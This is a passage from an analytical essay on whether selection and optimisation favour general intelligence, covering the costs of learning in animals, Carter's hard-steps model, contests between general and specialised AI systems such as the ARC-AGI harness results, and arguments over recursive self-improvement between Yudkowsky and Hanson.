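### What brains and learning cost

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Gram for gram, the brain uses roughly twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. Learning also takes time, and an animal can make fatal mistakes while it is still learning.

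Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured a less obvious drawback of learning ability. They had bred fruit flies for learning by offering them two fruit-flavoured jellies, one containing bitter quinine, and later offering the same flavours without quinine. They raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Over many generations the flies became better at learning which flavour to avoid.

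Mery and Kawecki then tested how well the larvae of these flies competed for scarce food. Selection for learning had made the larvae in every replicate population worse competitors than control larvae, whether or not they ever used their learning ability. Crossing the replicate populations did not remove the difference, so inbreeding was not the cause.

*Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports the reverse experiment, in which fly populations that evolved on poor food became worse at learning. In other experiments, flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives.

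The drawbacks of learning are not always so large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as control wasps, grew as large and produced as many eggs. But when the selection stopped, their learning ability gradually declined towards its old level, which suggests that it still had a small drawback. The benefits of learning can also make up for its drawbacks. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* cites an experiment in which grasshoppers that learned better grew faster.

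In the break-even formula from the first section, these burdens are part of *G*, the one-off investment in a general method. An organism has to put food and time into it, and have fewer offspring, before the ability is useful.

### When variation favours a generalist

Ecologists call a species a generalist if it can live in many habitats or eat many foods. Whether generalists beat specialists depends on how the environment varies. Suppose a plant specialised for wet conditions leaves 2 surviving offspring in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry one, while a generalist leaves 1.1 in either. The specialist's average is higher, at 1.2. But growth compounds from year to year. Over one wet and one dry year, the specialist's numbers change by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it is dying out, while the generalist's change by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so it spreads.

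Now suppose that some fields are always wet and others always dry. A wet specialist and a dry specialist can each keep to their own fields and leave 2 offspring every year, so each outcompetes the generalist there. So variation over time tends to favour a generalist, while variation across space can favour several specialists.

A generalist does not have to be intelligent. It can have a tough body, a broad diet or a stock of inherited responses, as *E. coli* does. To see when learning is better, suppose an animal makes *m* similar decisions in its life. An inherited response is right a fraction *p* of the time. A learner gets its first *e* decisions wrong and is then right a fraction *q* of the time, and the machinery for learning has a cost *c*, measured in the same units. Learning is better if

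$$q\left(1-\frac{e}{m}\right) - c > p$$

If *q* is 0.9, *c* is 0.1 and the animal needs 10 decisions to learn, then over 100 decisions the left side is 0.71. Learning is better if the inherited response is right less than 71% of the time. For an animal that makes only 12 decisions in its life, the left side is 0.05, so almost any inherited response is better than learning.

The environment must therefore change often enough between generations to make inherited responses unreliable, but stay stable enough within a lifetime for past experience to be useful. If it changes from one decision to the next, *q* falls to the level of chance. In 2009, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this by exposing fruit flies to different patterns of change over 30 generations. Some patterns favoured learning and others selected against it, so variable environments do not always favour intelligence.

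Daniel Sol and colleagues studied records of more than 600 occasions when people released birds in new places. They reported in 2005 that species with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves. This fits Sol's cognitive buffer hypothesis, that larger brains help animals survive new or unpredictable conditions.

The value of learning also depends on how long an animal is likely to live. Burkart and colleagues argue that large brains require slow development and high survival, which heavy predation makes impossible. Octopuses are hard to reconcile with this argument, because most live only a year or two and many animals eat them. They may learn fast enough for learning to be worthwhile even in a short life, but nobody has established this.

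When conditions stop changing, selection can remove flexibility. Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* on glucose since 1988, and all twelve lost the ability to use another sugar, ribose, within 2,000 generations. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish, descend from relatives of jellyfish but have lost their entire nervous system. A lineage that evolves general ability therefore does not always keep it.

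### Why one technological species tells us little

Only one living species does mathematics and builds rockets. The fact that such a species evolved once doesn't establish either that evolution tends to produce one or that it almost never does.

The first inference doesn't account for an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

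How to reason from here is disputed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers of some type, such as evolved intelligent beings. Our existence is then no evidence about which possibility is true, because every such being would find the same thing. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one should favour hypotheses with more observers. That multiplies the odds of the easy case over the hard one by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. The assumption also implies that we should be certain the world contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance that it does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find such conclusions objectionable.

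Crows and octopuses are especially useful evidence because our existence didn't depend on them becoming intelligent, as it did on our own ancestors. The selection effect therefore has much less influence on evidence from outside our ancestry.

The second inference has a different weakness. The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so, by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, have disappeared, though researchers dispute how far modern humans were responsible.

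### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer how readily intelligence evolves from when it appeared on Earth. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for about another billion, so intelligence evolved fairly late. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should match the lifetime of the Sun, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence almost always fails to evolve before a planet becomes uninhabitable.

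He explained this by a few "hard steps", each with an expected waiting time longer than the time available. If *n* such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among the rare planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the fraction that have finished by time *t* is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

If we are 4.4 billion years into a period of 5.5 billion, then *t*/*T* is 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished by now. With seven steps, 21% would have, and with a hundred, about two in ten billion. The timing is compatible with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds. Carter first proposed one or two, using a much longer estimate of the habitable period, and revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

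The model cannot show how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successes. In those cases, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, even if one would normally take a million years. But the model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

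### A late window instead of unlikely steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason biologists suspect these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

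Mills and colleagues give other explanations for that. One is that repeated origins left no trace. Biologists long thought that the photosynthetic structures in plant and algal cells had originated only once, until they recognised a second case in an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out. Another is that the first lineage to succeed occupied the niche or changed the environment, so no other lineage could follow.

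They also reject Carter's assumption that nothing would have delayed an easy process. Judging from the highest settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. On this account, we arrived late because the planet became habitable for us late, and the organisms that made it habitable were a product of evolution.

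Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and they concede that the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely. Their argument removes a reason for thinking that human-level intelligence is improbable, but does not show that it is probable. Oxygen explains why there were no humans before 400 million years ago, but not how long animals took to evolve into humans after that.

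In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that two steps really were hard: the evolution of the genetic code and of symbolic language. Both need a code and something that can interpret it, and neither part is much use without the other. In cells, the genetic code even specifies the machinery that reads it. They use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, though they present their overall account as a conjecture. If they are right about language, animals as clever as crows could be common in the universe while human-level intelligence is rare.

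Responses to the criticism by Mills and colleagues vary. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) accepts that it weakens a well-known model of expanding alien civilisations that depends on hard steps. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) still treats the timescale for the origin of life as independent of the planet's habitable lifetime. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) repeats Carter's warning that the early appearance of life on Earth need not mean that life starts easily.

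### How well evolution fits the argument

Selection has favoured flexible learning where inherited behaviour became unreliable, what an animal learned stayed useful for long enough, and its body could support the brain it needed. These conditions resemble the argument's combination of diverse problems and limited resources. They also match the experiments on neural networks, in which the general method lasted longer when there were too many training tasks to memorise.

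The main difference is that evolution can divide problems among many species, whereas a developer who trains one network on everything needs that network to handle them all. Life as a whole faces a very wide range of problems, and selection has mostly dealt with them by producing millions of species, each adapted to a small part of the range. The *k* in the break-even formula should therefore count only the kinds of problem that a single lineage faces. For most lineages, that number has stayed small enough, or the answers stable enough, for inherited responses to take fewer resources than general intelligence.

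Evolution gives moderate support to the selection claim for flexible learning, because several distantly related lineages developed such learning separately. We know of only one lineage that reached human-level generality, and it also acquired language and accumulated knowledge over generations. We cannot determine from the fossil record whether crows or octopuses would eventually have reached it too.

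## Do general systems beat specialised ones?

Natural selection can produce a separate species for each way of life, and companies can likewise build a separate AI system for each task. But general and specialised AI systems compete directly in the market, because a customer can buy one general system or a dozen narrow ones. The first section's claim about competitive advantage concerns this competition, and prices and test scores give some evidence on it.

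### When one system costs less than many

The essay *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* gives the economic case for generality before questioning it. A general system can use the same representations in many domains, so it does not have to relearn the same things. It can also respond to problems that nobody foresaw.

In translation, one general network can replace many specialised ones. Training a separate translator for each ordered pair of a hundred languages would take 9,900 translators. In 2016 Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google trained one network on several pairs at once, and it could then translate from Portuguese to Spanish without having seen any examples of that pair. But 198 specialised translators are enough for a hundred languages if every translation goes through English.

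The economic case for general systems relies on the often unstated premise that one general system costs less than all the specialised ones combined. According to the essay, this is doubtful because the largest models are very expensive to train and run, and training on one task can harm performance on another.

The break-even formula in the first section left out running costs. Suppose that each of *k* tasks comes up *m* times, and that each use costs $r_G$ with the general system and $r_S$ with a specialist. As before, *G* is the one-off cost of the general system, *g* the cost of adapting it to a task, and *s* the cost of building a specialist. The general system is cheaper when

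$$G + k(g + m\,r_G) < k(s + m\,r_S), \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > \frac{G}{(s-g) - m(r_G - r_S)}$$

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. To take some invented figures, let the general system cost $90 million to build and $100,000 to adapt to each task, while a specialist costs $1 million. Each use costs 1 cent with the general system and 0.1 cents with a specialist.

| Uses per task | Extra running cost per task | Number of tasks at break-even |
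|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $9,000 | about 101 |
| 10 million | $90,000 | about 111 |
| 50 million | $450,000 | 200 |
| 90 million | $810,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | $900,000 | none |

The general system saves $900,000 in building costs for each specialist it replaces. If each task is run 100 million times, the extra 0.9 cents per use cancels this saving, however many tasks there are. Real tasks differ in how often they come up, so the cheapest arrangement is often to use specialists for a few very common tasks and a general system for the many rare ones.

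Unforeseen problems strengthen the case for the general system, because no specialised system exists for a new problem until someone builds one. The essay argues that this supports adaptability, which may be a different property from generality. It compares a system with 1,000 fixed abilities to one with 100 abilities that it can extend to slightly unfamiliar domains. The second is more valuable only if it can use each new domain as a step to the next. Otherwise, a long enough list of fixed abilities is just as useful, and the value comes from breadth.

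### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the best-known example of more general systems beating specialised ones. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned partly from human games and used features that programmers had designed for Go. AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, used neither. It learned only by playing against itself, and it beat the earlier version 100–0.

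AlphaZero then applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind ran against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. Its successor, MuZero, planned using a model it had learned of what moves lead to, instead of built-in rules of the game. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record average score on 57 Atari video games.

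Each step made the learning algorithm more general and the results no worse. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played chess could not play Go. So the history shows that a general learning method can produce better specialists than hand-crafting does, but not that one network playing every game would beat those specialists.

### Programming contests and mathematical olympiads

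OpenAI tested a general model against a specialised one in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). To make the specialised model, o1-ioi, OpenAI gave the general reasoning model o1 more training on programming problems and added a hand-designed strategy for choosing answers. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The general model was an early version of o1's successor, o3, and had no such strategy.

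OpenAI scored the models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that rates its users.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi competed under the same conditions as the human contestants and scored 213 points out of 600. OpenAI later ran a newer version of o3 on the same problems with the same limit on submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On some problems, o3 checked its fast program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs, a method it had learned on its own.

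In the table, specialising o1 added 541 points, so the specialist clearly beat the general model it was built from. The next general model, o3, scored 510 points higher than the specialist. But o3 had much more training than o1, and nobody reports a score for a specialised o3. The comparison therefore shows that progress in general models can overtake a specialist within months, but not that generality itself was the advantage.

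Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad followed a similar pattern. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs.

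At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's answers. Google's model was somewhat specialised, because Google had prepared it with a collection of worked solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Aristotle, a system that the company Harmonic built for mathematics, did equally well. It also solved five of the six problems, and a computer program checked its formal proofs.

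By 2026, developers were reporting research results as well as contest scores. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem about networks from the 1970s.

General systems may also be overtaking specialised ones in robot control. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). The company says this beat most AI systems built to control robots. The previous version scored 27.6%.

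### Chess, proteins and small puzzle-solvers

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish did not last. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network designed to run quickly on ordinary processors, and the engine has since won most of the major computer championships. It is free, runs on a phone, and was rated above 3,600 on computer chess lists in 2025. In August of that year, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general language models, and Magnus Carlsen estimated its strength at about 1,200. Ratings from different pools are only roughly comparable, but with a gap of 2,400 points, the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in a million games. Newer language models are probably much stronger than o3, but they would have to be roughly 2,400 points stronger to match Stockfish.

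In protein structure prediction, the leading systems are also specialists. AlphaFold 2, whose design includes knowledge of geometry and of how related proteins vary, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind assessment in 2020. Another specialist, Boltz-2 (2025), also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Its developers say it approaches the accuracy of detailed physical simulation while running more than 1,000 times faster. Simulation is the more general method, because the same physics applies to any molecule. Boltz-2 is another case of learned responses replacing a slow calculation that people need to repeat many times.

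Puzzles give the clearest comparison of costs. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on such puzzles. The network solved about 76% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in the first version. Training it and producing all the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip, which costs about $13 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

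ARC Prize's *Results*, a page from the foundation that runs the tests, lists several general models at 98.5% on the first version. The small network scored much lower on the second version, at about 17%. Its four hours of computing also exclude the researchers' work designing it to suit coloured grids. That work belongs in *s* in the break-even formula.

Specialised contest entries have improved quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24.03% on the private puzzles of the benchmark's second version, at about 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner scored 91.25%, with software that anyone can run offline. The best general model on ARC Prize's list, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, scored 95.8%. The contest and the list use different sets of puzzles, so the remaining gap is uncertain.

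### One model, two scores

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

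A system that needs 100 actions to finish a level that a person finishes in 10 scores 1% for that level. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, every leading general model scored below 1% overall.

In September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The run with the higher score cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

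Newer models show the same pattern in Faisal's report:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Quoting a single figure can easily mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses.

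The adapter is a general aid rather than a specialised one, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. In July, OpenAI found that these settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model had to work out the game afresh after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings of this kind but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how much a general system depends on its memory.

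In an experiment with Duke University, the general model Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness, which is software written for a specific task. It scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools hurt its entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest. Tufa, which later won the contest with 72.56%, credits its gains to better general base models and to letting the model work with images.

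A general model can also become partly specialised through its training. Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July 2026, after the format had become public. On a private collection of similar games, it improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows.

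### Why computer chips became more specialised

Early computers were special-purpose machines for jobs such as code-breaking. General-purpose processors later displaced most of them, and then the trend reversed. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) attributes both changes to how fast general-purpose chips were improving.

A specialised chip costs a lot to design but is much faster at its own task. If general-purpose chips improve quickly, they soon catch up, and the investment is wasted. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose by 48% a year between 2000 and 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008. Suppose a specialised chip starts with ten times their performance per dollar and never improves. General-purpose chips would catch up in just under six years at the earlier rate, but would take about 24 years at 10% a year.

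Thompson and Spanuth also found that supercomputers with specialised processors were improving their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as those without. Specialisation works best when a computation splits into many parallel parts, follows a regular pattern, rarely needs data from memory, and tolerates low precision. Programs that lack these features have to stay on the slower general-purpose chips.

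The switch to specialised chips can also reinforce itself, because each user who leaves general-purpose chips takes away revenue that would have paid to improve them. They then improve more slowly, and more users leave. When Thompson and Spanuth wrote, a factory for the most advanced chips cost about $7 billion to build, and only three of the 25 manufacturers that had made such chips around 2000 still did.

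The same model fits the programming contests. o1-ioi gained a large advantage from specialisation, but general models were improving so fast that the advantage disappeared within half a year. If progress in general models slowed, specialised models would keep their lead for longer and more of them would be worth building.

The trend towards specialised chips does not show that AI itself is becoming narrower. These chips perform the matrix multiplications on which nearly all neural networks depend, so they make general models cheaper to run. DeepMind used 5,000 of them to generate AlphaZero's training games. Specialisation can therefore work better at one level of a system while generality works better at another.

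### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a collection of services could do everything people want from a general agent. A service in his sense performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time. To develop a drug, for example, a company might use separate services to search the literature, propose molecules and plan trials, and people would decide between stages what to do next.

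Drexler argues that developing an AI service is itself a task, which involves collecting data, choosing a design, training and testing. AI services can increasingly do each of these. If engineers had to build every service by hand, a collection of services would have only a long list of narrow abilities, but one that can produce new services on demand can also handle unforeseen problems. No single component needs to have learned everything or to pursue long-term goals of its own.

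One objection to Drexler's position is that someone has to decide where one service ends and the next begins, and bad boundaries lose information. Older translation software had separate components for matching phrases, reordering them and judging fluency. Networks trained on the whole task replaced these pipelines in the 2010s, partly because no engineer had to specify what each stage should pass on. Drexler's position is stronger where the stages have natural boundaries or where people want to inspect intermediate results.

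Current systems combine general and specialised features. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Each subagent had a limited job, as a service would, but the model did not need a separate training run for each job. So Drexler can be right that bounded tasks are enough, even if a single general model performs most of them.

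### General systems that build specialists

A general system can build specialised ones, so the two need not compete. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the game.

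Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 devised a new method for predicting the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies into cells. In the company's tests, the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 capsids. If independent biologists confirm this, a general model will have contributed a specialised method to a field that specialists have led.

The costs also favour this arrangement. Once the general system exists, the invented figures above make a specialist worthwhile only for tasks with more than 100 million uses. If the general system can build one for $190,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold falls to 10 million:

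$$m > \frac{s-g}{r_G-r_S} = \frac{\$190{,}000-\$100{,}000}{\$0.009} = 10\ \text{million}$$

A better general system may therefore end up doing a smaller share of the routine work, because it makes its own replacements cheaper.

Companies already divide work in a similar way, although the cheaper model is often a smaller general one. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a Meta model that costs 10 cents for the same number and handles repetitive tasks while a larger model plans. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic recommends its small Haiku model for simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting information.

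Some specialists are adapted general models. o1-ioi, for example, began as o1, and the extra training only had to add what was specific to programming contests. This lowers *s*, but it also makes the specialist's success depend partly on earlier general training. A win by such a specialist is therefore poor evidence that its developers could have done without the general model.

### What optimisation favours and what developers fund

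*Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* distinguishes two reasons why general AI might seem inevitable. Generality might emerge automatically as developers train larger models on more data, or companies might build it because they fear a competitor will do so first. Only the first supports the claim that optimisation favours generality, because fear of competitors would lead companies to spend just as much on general AI even if narrow systems were the better investment.

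General-purpose processors owed part of their lead over specialised designs to funding, which can look like a technical advantage. They attracted more users, whose purchases paid for better chips, which attracted still more users. General AI models may benefit from the same cycle. A company that sells one model to millions of customers can spend far more on improving it than a laboratory that serves a few thousand structural biologists.

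The rules of a test also affect which kind of system wins. ARC Prize's contest limits computing power and makes entrants run their systems offline, which favours efficient, purpose-built software. Its leaderboard for commercial models favours generality by excluding harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. A win in either therefore shows little about whether general or specialised systems would do better without those rules.

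A fairer experiment would give both sides the same computing power, data and number of researchers. One team would build a general system and the other a set of specialists for the same list of tasks, and the judges would add some tasks that neither team had seen. The nearest published comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi, which began from the same model. The specialist, o1-ioi, did better, but it received extra training. The test also covered only one kind of task, so a general system had no chance to use what it learned from one kind of task on another.

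If general models lead mainly because they attract more money, their lead should shrink when specialised models have the same budget. If they lead because they share learning across tasks, the lead should remain at equal budgets and grow with the number of tasks.

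## Does generality make further optimisation easier?

A general system that can build specialists can also work on the methods that will produce its successor. The feedback claim, that generality makes further optimisation easier, relies on something like this. A solver could make further optimisation easier by applying what it knows to new problems, by becoming a better learner, or by improving the optimiser that produces the next solver.

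### Transfer, learning to learn and a better optimiser

Transfer requires problems that share parts. Spanish speakers learn Portuguese quickly because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar, but knowing Spanish doesn't help them learn chess. Transfer also can't save more work than the new problem would have taken without it.

Learning one task can also make a network worse at another. Negative transfer occurs when several tasks compete for the same network, and forgetting occurs when tasks come one after another. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums involving the number one, then sums involving the number two. As it learned the second set, it forgot the first. Developers can prevent this by mixing old material into new training, but the amount of old material keeps growing. If each kind of problem took one lesson to learn or review, a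 learner that reviewed every earlier kind each time it learned a new one would need 5,050 lessons to learn a hundred kinds, instead of 100.

Learning to learn makes a learner faster at picking up new problems. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems in which food lay under one of two objects, always the same one within a problem. The monkeys needed many tries at first, but after a few hundred problems they chose correctly on the second try about 97% of the time, because they had learned to stay with an object that had food under it and to switch otherwise. The transformers that learned to label new sets of scrambled digits acquired a similar skill. Both the monkeys and the transformers needed many learning problems of the same form, and there is a limit to how much either can improve. Harlow's monkeys could hardly get better, because the first try is always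 a guess and they were already right on nearly every second try.

Long experience can even make a learner worse at learning new tasks. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two classes of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. The networks kept their ability to learn if the researchers continually reset a few of the least used units.

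To improve the optimiser itself, a solver must be good at research, and there must be a reliable way to test its ideas and carry the successful ones into the next system. The Gödel machine does this in theory, using proofs to test its ideas. A better optimiser affects every later generation of solvers, so one gain can lead to others.

### Good's argument and the missing number

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

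The argument relies on generality, because the machine is good at design only as part of being good at everything. But it doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be. David Chalmers stated the missing premise, that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the question as one about returns on investment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its earlier gains to improve itself.

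In the simplest model, each unit of improvement causes *r* further units, each of those causes *r* more, and so on. The total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as *r* is below 1.

| *r* | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 | none |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 64 | none |

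The same sum gives the pace of progress when people contribute one new unit every round. With *r* at 0.5, the pace rises towards two units a round and levels off there. The table also shows that a strong loop is hard to recognise early on. After five rounds, a loop that will level off at 10 units has produced 4.7, and one that will never level off has produced 7.7.

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the same factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The speed of a loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *r*. For AI, a round could take months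 if it means developing a new model, or minutes if it means a program editing its own code.

Yudkowsky sets out arguments for different values of *r*. On the pessimistic side, many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance, so an AI that puts in *w* units of work might gain only log *w*. With a million units of work, the gain is 13.8, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the gain by about 0.00001.

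On the optimistic side, he argues from human evolution that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is very oversimplified. The evidence also comes from our own ancestry, where the selection effect described earlier is strongest.

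### Thousands of small insights

Yudkowsky had already debated the subject with Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He then gave a similar real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

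Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He says that tools often improve one another for a while, but that such bursts usually end quickly, and only three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor can use its output to make further progress, and that Engelbart's loop was weak in this respect. In a 2013 paper, he argued that farming, science and computers made many further discoveries possible, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge human brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to get more hardware and better algorithms for its own thinking.

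A recent measurement supports Hanson's description of how progress happens. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. A 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

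But progress through many small insights does not require many people. A company can run thousands of agents at once, and a computer can time a training run without anyone's help. Hanson's objection is stronger where the insights come from using a tool, as when customers discover that it fails in their hospital or factory. An AI developer cannot learn this just by running more agents.

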